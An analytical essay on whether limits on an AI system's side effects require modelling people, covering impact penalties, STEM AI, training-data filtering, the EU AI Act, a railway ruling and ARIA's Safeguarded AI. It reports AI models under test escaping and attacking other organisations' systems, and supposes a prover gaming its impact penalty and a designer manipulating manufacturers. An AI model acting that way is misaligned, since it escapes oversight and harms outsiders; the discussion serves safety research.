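A rule that favours materials that break down quickly mentions only chemistry, but people would adopt it because of what long-lasting chemicals might do to them. So a boundary can leave people out of its wording and still depend on them for its justification. The case that a boundary can't do without people at all runs as follows:

1. If a system's output is useful, it changes something outside the system's domain.
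2. Physics marks no point at which the effects of that output stop.
3. A boundary on effects therefore needs a list of the effects that count.
4. Only what people care about can justify putting one effect on the list and leaving another off.
5. The boundary therefore refers to people.
6. A system that keeps to the boundary must therefore model people.

If every step of the argument holds, a materials-design AI can't respect a useful boundary without knowing something about what people want. The first five steps hold with some qualifications, but the last doesn't follow from them.

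### Why physics doesn't draw the line

Useful output almost certainly has effects outside the domain. If staff destroy the sealed prover's disk every night, the prover has almost no outside effects, but nobody has a use for it. Even a mathematician who wants a theorem only for its beauty has to read it, and will probably tell colleagues about it.

The claim that physics marks no cut-off is easier to dispute, because physics offers ways to sort effects. One way is to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. This removes the voter's breakfast from the list, but it leaves many effects that nobody minds, such as the warm air above a data centre, which engineers can predict quite accurately.

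In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan gave the example of someone deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city, which surely counts as a side effect. He asked what distinguishes it from effects that don't count, except that people care about it more. Victoria Krakovna repeated her view that a useful measure probably can't be independent of human values.

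Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point with a joke in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. A team announces a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three switch on a coloured light, and the fourth either starts a nuclear war or switches on a yellow light, but the team can never remember which. A definition of impact based only on the form of the outputs can't distinguish the war from the light. Armstrong also objects to penalties on irreversible change. Strictly speaking, every change is irreversible, including the way air swirls in a room, so a designer who protects a vase and ignores the air has already drawn on human values.

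The best reply to the third step is that some boundaries need no list of effects. A gate that passes only files the Lean kernel accepts is exact, and its definition doesn't refer to people. So the argument doesn't apply to output limits, or to limits on a system's knowledge or objective. But the same gate would pass the invented proof that breaks encryption. A penalty so high that the system never acts also needs no list, and it would block that proof, but it would block every other proof too. The argument is about boundaries meant to stop harm and let useful work through.

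### The rule and the reason for it

What people care about may not be the only possible justification for the list. The suffering of a whale might matter whether or not anybody minds it, and a builder who believes this would list harm to whales for the whales' sake, though the builder would still have to rely on some person's judgement about whales. A builder could also list losses that would set back almost any goal, such as the loss of a power grid, without asking whose goals matter. Like impact penalties, this works for crude disasters but misses the private letters. Armstrong's title states a middle position, that a measure of impact needs some human preferences but a simplified version of them is enough.

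The fifth step, that the boundary refers to people, is true of the reasons for the boundary but not necessarily of its wording. European Union law limits the nickel released by metal objects worn against the skin, such as watch cases, to 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week. The limit exists because nickel gives many people a rash, but it is defined only by a mass, an area and a time. A laboratory can check it by leaving the object in artificial sweat for a week.

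### What the designers know and what the system knows

An AI materials designer could obey the nickel limit without representing rashes or the people who wear watches. It would only have to predict how fast an alloy corrodes in salty, slightly acidic water. Only the doctors and officials who wrote the limit would need to know about people. The argument's last step fails because designers can consult human values when they write a rule and then give the system only the finished rule.

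Kumar and Garrabrant ask for this. They say that avoiding human models requires people, or systems without human models, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on humans. They admit that this is difficult. An explicit specification usually leaves out something people care about, which is one reason researchers prefer to let the machine work out what its users mean. Nobody knows how to automate that work without modelling the users. It is also unclear what to do with the results. Giving everyone access to a system that has solved theorem proving, or can build objects atom by atom, wouldn't obviously lead to a future they would want.

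The main objection to finished rules is that a fixed list misses effects nobody foresaw, and a system can't judge new effects without the knowledge its builders withheld. Suppose the designer finds a cheap, strong alloy for railway brakes that squeals unbearably when it rubs against steel, and nobody thought to list noise. The designer might be able to calculate the squeal's pitch and loudness, but under its rule a squeal is no different from a change of colour. To recognise the problem, the designer would need to know what people find unpleasant.

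This is a real drawback, but better knowledge of people would not have caught every missed effect. The chemists who chose the refrigerant in 1928 knew plenty about people but did not know that its chlorine would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Recognising a new poison takes knowledge of lungs and livers, which is not a human model.

Builders can also divide the work between the designer and people. The designer could report the physical properties in which a new alloy differs most from alloys already in use. People would read the report, notice the squeal and add a limit on noise to the list of limits, and the designer would still need no human model. But a new alloy may differ from old ones in thousands of ways, and a report short enough to read has to leave most of them out. The designer would need a human model to sort the differences by what readers would want to know. It could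 sort them by size without one, but the squeal might then come too far into the report for anyone to reach it. Nobody will read the reports if the designer produces a new alloy every second.

Arbital's entry on the behaviorist genie allows a compromise. Besides its approved class of simple models, the genie might have a better model of what the programmers intend, as long as that model isn't good enough for the genie to manipulate them. A table of the noises that people dislike would count as a model of humans, but it would hardly help the designer deceive anybody.

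So the last step should be replaced with the weaker claim that somebody has to keep judging new effects for as long as the system produces new things. If people do the judging, the system does not need to model them, but it can work safely only as fast as they can read.

### Garrabrant and Shah on human models

In February 2021, two years after *Thoughts on Human Models*, Scott Garrabrant discussed the subject with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Both worried mainly that a system that models people is close to one that manipulates them, and that its overseers might be unable to detect the manipulation in advance.

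Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 on how much they model people, instead of dividing them into those that do and those that don't. He claimed that a system's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on who provides the feedback that trains it. His example was iterated amplification, a method in which an AI system learns from human experts who have AI assistants. Shah thought developers could use it to build a highly capable physics system that knew little about people, even though people had trained it.

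Garrabrant was less sure, because in such methods people usually judge how the system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Feedback on results can contain almost no information about people. The Lean kernel, for example, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who is watching. But nobody knows how to define good reasoning without relying on human judgement, so a system that gets feedback on its reasoning will learn something about its judges. Shah came to accept this for systems that do physics. He guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the information about people in such a system by ten, though he said he had made up the number. In a system for sales or marketing, it would make almost no difference, since the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

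A drawback of MONA is that an overseer's approval of each step teaches an AI that designs materials what that overseer finds sensible. The builders of a theorem prover can easily avoid this, because the kernel checks results within minutes. The builders of a materials AI may wait years to learn how an alloy performs, so they have a much stronger reason to judge the AI's reasoning instead.

Since 2019, Garrabrant had come to base his caution mainly on what an overseer can see inside a system. He thought researchers might learn, with perhaps twenty years of work, to tell a superintelligent system's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about people. He saw no hope of telling honest from manipulative reasoning about people, because both involve predicting how a person will respond to a sentence. If he is right, overseers could enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more easily than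 a ban on manipulation, although the first ban forbids far more. This is a better argument for a knowledge limit than the observation that ignorant systems manipulate less, because it explains why builders might give up harmless knowledge too.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and their disagreement came down largely to that. Neither of them had an experiment to settle it.

A listener asked whether reasoning about agents in general belongs inside the boundary. A system that has never heard of humans might still work out how to attack whatever agent is running it. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and he worried that no system could become very powerful without it. Shah agreed that it should probably stay outside the boundary. This restriction would be awkward for a theorem prover, because game theory is part of mathematics,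 so the prover could learn a good deal about agents without leaving its domain.

They also discussed how long a system's ignorance of people would protect them. Shah expected a science-only system somewhat smarter than people to be fairly safe, because it could hardly plan a well-timed betrayal of people it knew nothing about. He was more afraid of a vastly smarter one, which might study the outside world to get more resources and quickly learn about the people there. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach indefinitely.

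Shah said an AI could almost certainly do superhuman science without modelling people, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against an AI becoming good at scientific reasoning in general without learning from people how to reason. Such a system would have to discover reasoning for itself, through something like evolution. Garrabrant pointed out that this has its own danger, because people may not understand the resulting reasoning.

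In the end Shah thought the path through human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the alternative, and he would not have put resources into the alternative. Garrabrant's case for the alternative depended on a science-only system being possible, being safer, and being able to do enough to protect the world from other AI systems. He thought all three were likely enough to hold together that the approach deserved much more attention than it was getting.

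### Traces of people in technical work

Even if it is worth keeping a system ignorant of people, builders may not be able to do so. Kumar and Garrabrant note that tasks that seem unrelated to people still contain information about them. A set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed it. A request for a cobalt-free alloy that stays strong at 900 degrees suggests that its senders build engines or furnaces and have some reason to avoid cobalt.

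Traces like these are a weak objection to a knowledge limit, because a designer that learns somebody avoids cobalt has learned little about how to change their mind. But the traces accumulate, and a designer that receives a million requests will know a lot about what its customers want.

A designer that learns from published research must also allow for researchers making mistakes and sometimes exaggerating. The Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the truth of a statement as separate from the fact that somebody made it, which requires it to represent people as speakers who may lie or be wrong. A designer without such a representation would have to treat everything it read as true, or learn only from measurements that its builders trusted.

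The Arbital entry indirectly shows why people are so hard to leave out. It also proposes that the genie not model distant alien civilisations, and it predicts that this ban would disturb the rest of the system's knowledge very little, since no aliens are visible and the data can be explained without them. People, by contrast, chose which alloys to test, wrote down the results and rounded the numbers, so a system that isn't allowed to consider them will find patterns in its data that it can't explain. If the system can modify itself, the ban also has to survive every modification.

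### STEM AI

The most direct proposal for an ignorant system is *STEM AI* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which Evan Hubinger describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't representing anything outside its sandbox.

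Hubinger himself objects that the best possible STEM AI would probably pursue goals that put it at odds with people, for much the same reason as the prover in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe. The hope is that training never produces such a system, because the model never reasons about the world outside its sandbox. But he warns that even a model like this could create other models that do. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from searching internally for good plans, or limit every such search to one step ahead. Hubinger thinks that leaving out models of humans might make either condition easier to enforce, since modelling an agent tends to make a system more like an agent.

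He also asks whether anyone would want a system confined to technical problems. Such a system has far fewer uses than a general one, although advances in medicine or nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else AI has to offer. His most serious worry is that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. The other ten proposals might help researchers align later systems, but STEM AI can't, because its safety depends on never thinking about people or what they want. One possible remedy is to aim it at problems such as whole-brain emulation, the running of a copy of a human brain on a computer. Garrabrant mentioned brain scanning in 2021 for a similar purpose. In both cases, an AI that knows nothing about minds would have to produce a machine that contains one, and people would have to judge whether the copy was faithful.

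### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Most large models learn from text that people wrote, so the obvious way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to remove the text about it. Experiments since 2025 show that this works well for some subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched the training data for a list of terms such as "pathogen". Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. They then trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

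The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material (a token is a word or part of a word). The models withstood more than ten times as much of this material as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

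The filter had a clear weakness, because a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A prover with no knowledge of people could likewise learn about them from the messages its users send.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, rather than whole documents, out of training data to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but its results in other subjects didn't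 suffer. The method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on much larger ones.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. After some further training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. This matters for the behaviorist genie, which needs a reliable way to notice when it starts to model a person. A system may not need to understand a subject to notice that it has strayed into it, although the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

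All of this is good evidence that builders can keep a model ignorant of a technical subject, but much weaker evidence that they can keep it ignorant of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Knowledge of people is spread even more widely than abusive text. Every textbook contains its author's guesses about what readers will find confusing, and no filter can remove those guesses while keeping the textbook intact.

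A model can also learn from a little stray text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short quotations in them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) aims to make imperfect labels less damaging by training the model so that unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the network, which developers can then remove. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than two filters caused. The stricter filter had discarded the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. A filter that was equally strict about people would have to discard most of Wikipedia.

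A date is far easier to define than "information about people", but a boundary based on one can still let excluded text through. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model meant to be trained only on English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to catch later text, but some still got in, which can happen when a document is misdated or an old book has a new introduction. The model could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. This knowledge was patchy, as the model also gave answers that called a second world war doubtful, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

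Modern influence also reached the model through feedback. Levine and colleagues used a version of Claude to judge the model's answers, and after this training, an earlier, smaller version of the model wrote in the style of modern internet lists. Garrabrant's concern about feedback applies here even though the judge was a machine.

Their model also shows how much a system can learn about an unfamiliar subject from its prompt. It had read nothing about digital computers, yet it solved a few programming problems after seeing examples. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example, so the prompt supplied only a little of the missing knowledge. A more capable model would presumably learn more from the same prompt.

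### What ignorance costs

The builders of a prover could avoid using any human text. Garrabrant pointed out that people have built a Go program that doesn't model humans, and thought a system might learn mathematics in a similar way, by generating its own problems. If the Lean kernel checked its proofs, neither its data nor its feedback would have to come from people.

But Alpöge used Claude, a general model trained on human writing, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in November 2026. General models have also begun to do well in protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which is usually a job for specialised models. It also reported that proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding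 to five different targets in laboratory tests. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how well machine learning would do on hard technical problems compared with language. Models trained on language have since turned out to be very good at technical problems.

It also supports the commenter on the behaviorist genie who expected builders to refuse so large a loss of ability. But it doesn't show that Claude needed to understand people to prove theorems. Human writing contains mathematics, careful reasoning and knowledge of people together, and developers have had little commercial reason to separate them. Nobody has trained a leading model without knowledge of people and measured how much mathematical ability it lost. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, performance in biology fell only slightly, which suggests that the loss in mathematics could be modest too, if anyone could work out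 what to remove.

The protein work also suggests an arrangement in which only part of the system models people. According to OpenAI, specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose among the candidates. Models that do only this need no information about OpenAI's customers. A builder could go further and have a general model turn a customer's vague wish into a precise specification, such as a limit on nickel, then pass only the specification to a specialised design model. Kumar and Garrabrant's approach rules this out, because the system that writes the specification would itself model humans. A general model with a plan of its own could write that plan into the specification, and the design model would carry it out without understanding it. People would therefore have to check every line of the specification and look for anything it left out.

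## Who decides which effects count

People who check a specification line by line also have to decide how much evidence of a harm is enough to add a line about it. They can use chemistry to estimate how likely an alloy's dust is to damage the lungs, but they still have to decide what likelihood is high enough to justify a line. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, and the people who sell the alloy may judge this very differently from the people who breathe the dust.

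### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples are a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We want to be much surer about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

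A little arithmetic shows how it bears on a boundary. Let p be the probability that a new alloy powder is harmful, L the loss if a laboratory releases a harmful powder, and G the loss if it withholds a harmless one. Releasing the powder has the lower expected loss when pL is less than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p < G / (G + L)

Suppose the laboratory's managers set G at 1 and L at 99. They will release the powder if p is below 1%. The workers who will handle it set L at 999, so they would release it only if p is below 0.1%. If the tests show that p is 0.5%, the managers will release the powder and the workers would not, although both accept the tests and neither has made an error. By the same logic, the United States banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators, although the evidence about ozone was the same for both.

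The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let whoever has to act do the weighing. An AI materials designer would then print "0.5%" next to the recipe. Rudner had already answered that reporting 0.5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and that this also requires enough evidence.

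Heather Douglas gives a more convincing answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists make such choices long before they have a final figure. In one of her cases, experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of cancers. Someone has to decide whether each borderline slide shows cancer, at the risk of needless regulation if they count too many and of leaving people exposed if they count too few. Anyone who reads only the total can't see those choices.

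The designer's 0.5% would depend on many such choices, such as how many years the simulated worker breathes the dust and which organs the simulation includes. The designer prints no probability for an effect that nobody chose to calculate. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the boundary, able to explain why an effect was left off and with the power to add it. Inductive risk doesn't make all boundaries equally good. If the tests had put p at 30%, for example, the managers and the workers would have agreed.

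### Five candidates

The developer can act earliest, by changing the score, the training data or the output gate before anything is released, and it usually understands the system best. But it bears most of the cost of holding a product back and often only a small part of the harm. If the laboratory in the example expected to pay for a tenth of the loss, it would use 9.9 for L instead of 99 and release the powder at any probability below about 9%. Laws that make companies pay for harm can partly correct this incentive. Companies also don't always act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, withheld the methods behind their cryptography findings.

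One reason to let the user decide which effects count is that the user knows what the output is for. A firm that orders an alloy knows whether it will go into a saucepan or a bridge, and the developer may not. However, each user sees only its own use. A refrigerator factory that switched to CFCs in 1935 made no measurable difference to the ozone layer by itself, so it could truthfully have left ozone off its list of effects, as could every other factory. Some users also want to cause harm, and they would be choosing the rule meant to stop them.

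A regulator can add up effects over many users. It can also hold competing companies to the same list of effects, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But it often learns about a system late, and from the developer it is supposed to check. Its authority also usually ends at a border, which gases and theorems can easily cross.

The people affected have the best moral claim, because the loss is theirs. They may also know things that nobody else has thought of. Rail passengers, for example, would soon report a brake alloy that squeals. But the people affected are hard to identify in advance. In 1928 nobody could have consulted the people who would live under a thinner ozone layer in 1985, many of whom weren't born yet. They also can't each have a veto, because almost any important theorem or material leaves somebody worse off. Douglas argued in later work that scientists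 who don't want to weigh the consequences of their errors must let outsiders take part in their decisions. The same seems right for a developer, but the outsiders will mostly have to be representatives of the people affected.

The remaining candidate to decide which effects count is the system itself. If it produces an alloy every second, nothing else can keep up with it, and it may foresee consequences that people miss. But to judge whether a squeal matters, it needs the model of humans that its developer withheld. It may also have a reason to choose badly. Under an impact penalty, a prover that wrote its own list of variables would gain by leaving out private communications, because it could then publish the invented code-breaking proof almost without penalty. The developer can avoid this by giving the job to a second AI system that gains nothing from the answer, like the second copy in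 the Scientist AI proposal. But the developer would still have to tell that system which harms to estimate and how probable a harm must be before it withholds an answer, so the developer would again be deciding which effects count.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets the provider decide first which effects count. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider's decision depends largely on two definitions in Article 3 of the Act.

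The *intended purpose* of a system is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider defines this purpose in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other software, such as a second AI.

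For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, the European Commission's *Article 9* uses these definitions to set the provider's duties. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse, and any others found in data it collects after the sale. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgment. For many high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the same company describes the system's purpose, anticipates its misuse and decides how much risk is acceptable.

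Both definitions classify uses, but an effect can do harm without any misuse. A mathematician who asks a prover for a proof and publishes it is using the prover as intended. If the proof breaks encryption, the harm can count only as a risk of proper use. It would probably qualify, because privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. But the provider's duty covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or technical information, and a provider could argue that no redesign would make a true theorem harmless.

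The refrigerant would have escaped for the simpler reason that nobody in 1928 could reasonably have foreseen the damage. The toxic molecules are harder to judge because it is unclear what counts as reasonably foreseeable. A stranger might think within a minute of misusing a drug-design system by reversing its score, yet Fabio Urbina's team worked on such systems for years without thinking of it.

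In any case, neither a theorem prover nor a materials designer would normally be on the high-risk list. The Act covers distant effects in its rules for the most capable *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must deal with *systemic risk*, which includes foreseeable harm to public security or to society as a whole that can spread at scale. A broken cipher could cause such harm. The Claude model that found the Riemann proof could fall under these rules, but a prover that could do only mathematics would not, because it would not be general-purpose. A builder who follows Kumar and Garrabrant's advice therefore has less of a legal duty to consider distant effects than one who ignores it. The code-breaking proof shows that narrow systems can have broad effects, which undermines the case for this lighter duty.

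The decision can also pass to the user. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers without realising it.

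### Tests that reached outsiders

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, contains two exemptions for research. The first covers AI built and put to use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with its output. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

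On its face, the first exemption covers a prover that a university builds and uses only for mathematics, and every proof it produces. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the exemption narrowly. He separates scientific research from research aimed at a product, and borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. A company that uses an AI materials designer to develop alloys for sale would fail that test. Pistillo admits that a project's size is a doubtful guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still pure science.

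Researchers have complained that the exemptions are too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish their code or models alongside a paper, as many do, may become liable under the Act.

In 2026 the argument turned to the second exemption, after AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first round of such requests covered security and the environments in which models run, among other topics. Scannell objected, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company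 has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. According to its *Scope and objectives* page, the Act does not apply to research and development before release. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties of providers of advanced models run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

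The Act's wording doesn't clearly support either side. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that the system complies. The models did get outside, but nobody had planned a test there.

The Commission's conclusion could also rest on Pistillo's argument that the exemption for testing ends when a company starts using a system for its own work, even if it never sells it. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. If OpenAI's staff already relied on that model for ordinary work, the exemption would no longer cover it on Pistillo's reading. That might still depend on where they worked, because the Act's definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union".

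Scannell's reading is more natural for a model that nobody has used outside a test. The official's position is fairer to outsiders, who suffer the same damage whatever stage the model has reached. But it is a poor rule for drawing a boundary in advance, because a company would learn that the Act applied to it only after an escape, when it should already have assessed the risk of one. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

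Even if the Commission wins, its argument is about models that escape. A mathematician will publish a code-breaking proof even if the model that produced it never escapes.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

American courts have spent decades deciding how far officials must trace the effects of their decisions. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must study the significant environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The agency may then approve the project even if it finds that the project would cause harm.

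In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, approved about 88 miles of track in Utah to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. Its environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages and covered the railway's effects on wetlands and wildlife, among other things. The Board noted, but did not fully analyse, the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. A federal appeals court sided with them in 2023, reasoning that the Board should have studied these effects because they were foreseeable.

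The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, for five of them, rests on two main points.

The first is about where the effects of a project end. The law required the Board to consider the effects of the "proposed action", which was a railway. New wells and refineries would be separate projects, which other people would decide whether to build and over which the Board had no authority. The Board could foresee them, and some might never exist without the railway, but the majority required a closer causal connection and held that a separate project breaks the chain of causation. Distance alone does not break it, so if building the track sends dirt into a river and harms fish many miles away, that harm is still an effect of the track.

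The majority's second point was that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to look and in how much detail, because those choices involve judgements about facts, time and usefulness. Judges who kept demanding further study had also helped to turn short reports into enormous ones and delayed projects for years. The other three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. In their view, the Board had no reason to study what other people would do with the oil, because it could not lawfully have refused the railway on that basis.

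The ruling lets an agency stop counting effects at the point where somebody else takes charge, a limit that physics does not provide. Under the same rule, the effects of an AI materials designer would include dust from the laboratory's own furnace, even if the wind carried it to the next town, but probably not the products that other firms make from the alloy. For the prover, the rule would exclude nearly all effects, since strangers would write and use the code-breaking software.

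But the analogy is weak on the point that matters most for AI, which is whether anyone else oversees the effects left out. Leaving out the wells is easier to defend because other officials have some authority over drilling and refining. Nobody issues permits for using a theorem, so if the prover's developer leaves the attacks off its list because they are somebody else's project, perhaps nobody will consider them.

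The deference doesn't transfer well to AI developers either. The Board was a public body with statutory duties, it had to invite public comment, and it was not the company that wanted to build the railway. A developer that draws its own boundary is closer to the railway company writing and approving its own study. There is a case for deferring to an independent AI regulator on how far to trace effects, but not to the developer.

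A railway also doesn't persuade anyone to drill. The majority could treat drilling as the oil companies' own decision, but an AI system may choose its output for its effect on other people's decisions. Suppose an AI system that designs alloys is rewarded more when manufacturers adopt them, and it sends each design with an essay that plays on the manufacturers' fears. The manufacturers' choice is then a weak reason to stop counting the effects that follow. Farquhar and colleagues' delicate variables are meant for this case. A better rule for AI would stop counting effects at another person's decision only if the system had no incentive to influence that decision.

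### Who would notice a missing effect

Two designs for advanced AI share the decision more deliberately. Eric Drexler describes one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects very capable AI to take the form of many services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers a result. Services can also develop new services, but people choose which ones to build and what to do with the results.

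In a laboratory, one service might propose alloys, another might predict how they corrode, and a third might look for faults in the proposals. The staff would then pick an alloy to make. Drexler also suggests that AI could learn to predict what people approve of and use those predictions to advise planning services. One such adviser might warn that passengers will hate the squeal.

If nobody had listed noise, people would probably still notice it. The railway's engineers would fit the brakes to one train, hear them and choose another alloy. Because people experience the actual result at each step, they can object to effects they didn't think to list in advance. This works well for effects that are quick and nearby, but it would not have caught the refrigerant's effect on the upper atmosphere. Every refrigerator maker who compared the gases would have picked the CFC, and would have been right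 about its effects in the kitchen. Somebody could have ordered a service to study the upper atmosphere, but only after suspecting that there was something to study.

The arrangement also depends on people continuing to take part in decisions. A firm that lets AI services make decisions for one another will usually work faster than one that waits for its staff, but each decision it hands over removes a person who might have noticed effects outside a service's domain.

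The other design is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted to extend to physical systems something like the assurance that the Lean kernel gives for proofs. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, M, and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI system proposes a plan and supplies a proof that

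P(the plan breaks the specification, according to M) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest risk that the people will accept. A simple program checks the proof, and a gatekeeper lets the plan through only if it passes. While the plan is running, monitors compare events with the model's predictions, and a safe backup takes over if they diverge.

This makes the answer to Rudner's question explicit, because somebody has to write down ε and anyone who sees the specification can object that it is too high. ARIA has also funded research on how groups with different interests could agree on specifications and acceptable risks. As general models improved, ARIA moved away from developing its own specialised AI. By the end of 2025 it had shifted towards the mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and checking results against them.

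The checker can't detect an effect that is missing from the specification. If the specification for a brake alloy covers only strength, nickel and dust, the proof can be valid even if the brakes squeal. A gap in the model, M, is harder to spot. In 1928 a specification could have forbidden damage to the ozone layer, but M would have contained no reaction between chlorine and ozone, so CFCs would have passed with a correct proof. The monitors wouldn't have helped unless they were measuring ozone. Monitors suit an electricity grid much better, because a wrong prediction shows up there within seconds.

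Safeguarded AI instead offers a list that people can read before anyone makes a product. A lung specialist could see that the limit on dust ignores the finest particles. It is harder to notice that a whole subject is missing, and people may be less likely to look if there is an official proof of safety. The two designs would therefore reveal different omissions. A builder could use both by letting people try each product on a small scale and adding whatever they notice to the specification for the next one.

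A slow effect that builds up over many products could still get past both. The Antarctic scientists whose measurements revealed the ozone loss did not develop, use or regulate the gas, and no refrigerator company would have taken such measurements when checking its own products. Someone would have to pay for them before anybody suspected a harm, and whoever owned the specification would have to be willing to change it in response.
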